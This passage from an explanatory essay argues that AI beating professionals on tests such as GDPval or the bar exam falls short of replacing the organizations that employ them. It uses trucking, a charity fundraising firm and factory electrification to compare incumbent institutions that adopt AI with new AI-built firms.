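Beating a professional at a task is much easier than replacing the organization that employs them. GDPval gives the model full instructions and the files it needs, but at work, finding out what the client needs can be a large part of the job. The test also leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions included less context.

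The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay makes the same distinction about law and trucking. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge more than the judgment that goes into a legal filing. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, secure the freight, talk to customers and handle paperwork, so a self-driving truck still needs someone or something to do that work.

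The fundraising firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, about £36.50 per donor. To replace the firm, an AI's owner would have to find people willing to talk, win the charity's approval, collect real payments and answer complaints. The firm could more easily replace some of its canvassers with the same AI and keep its contracts.

An institution can assign people to any necessary task the AI can't yet do and give the AI the rest. An AI company can do the same by hiring people. The likely contest is therefore between an existing institution that adopts AI and a new one built around AI.

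The existing institution has customers, licenses and experienced staff, but it may struggle to reorganize. When factories switched to electricity, the large productivity gains took decades and came only after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. A new company can organize itself around AI from the start, so it might overtake an older rival with the same model.
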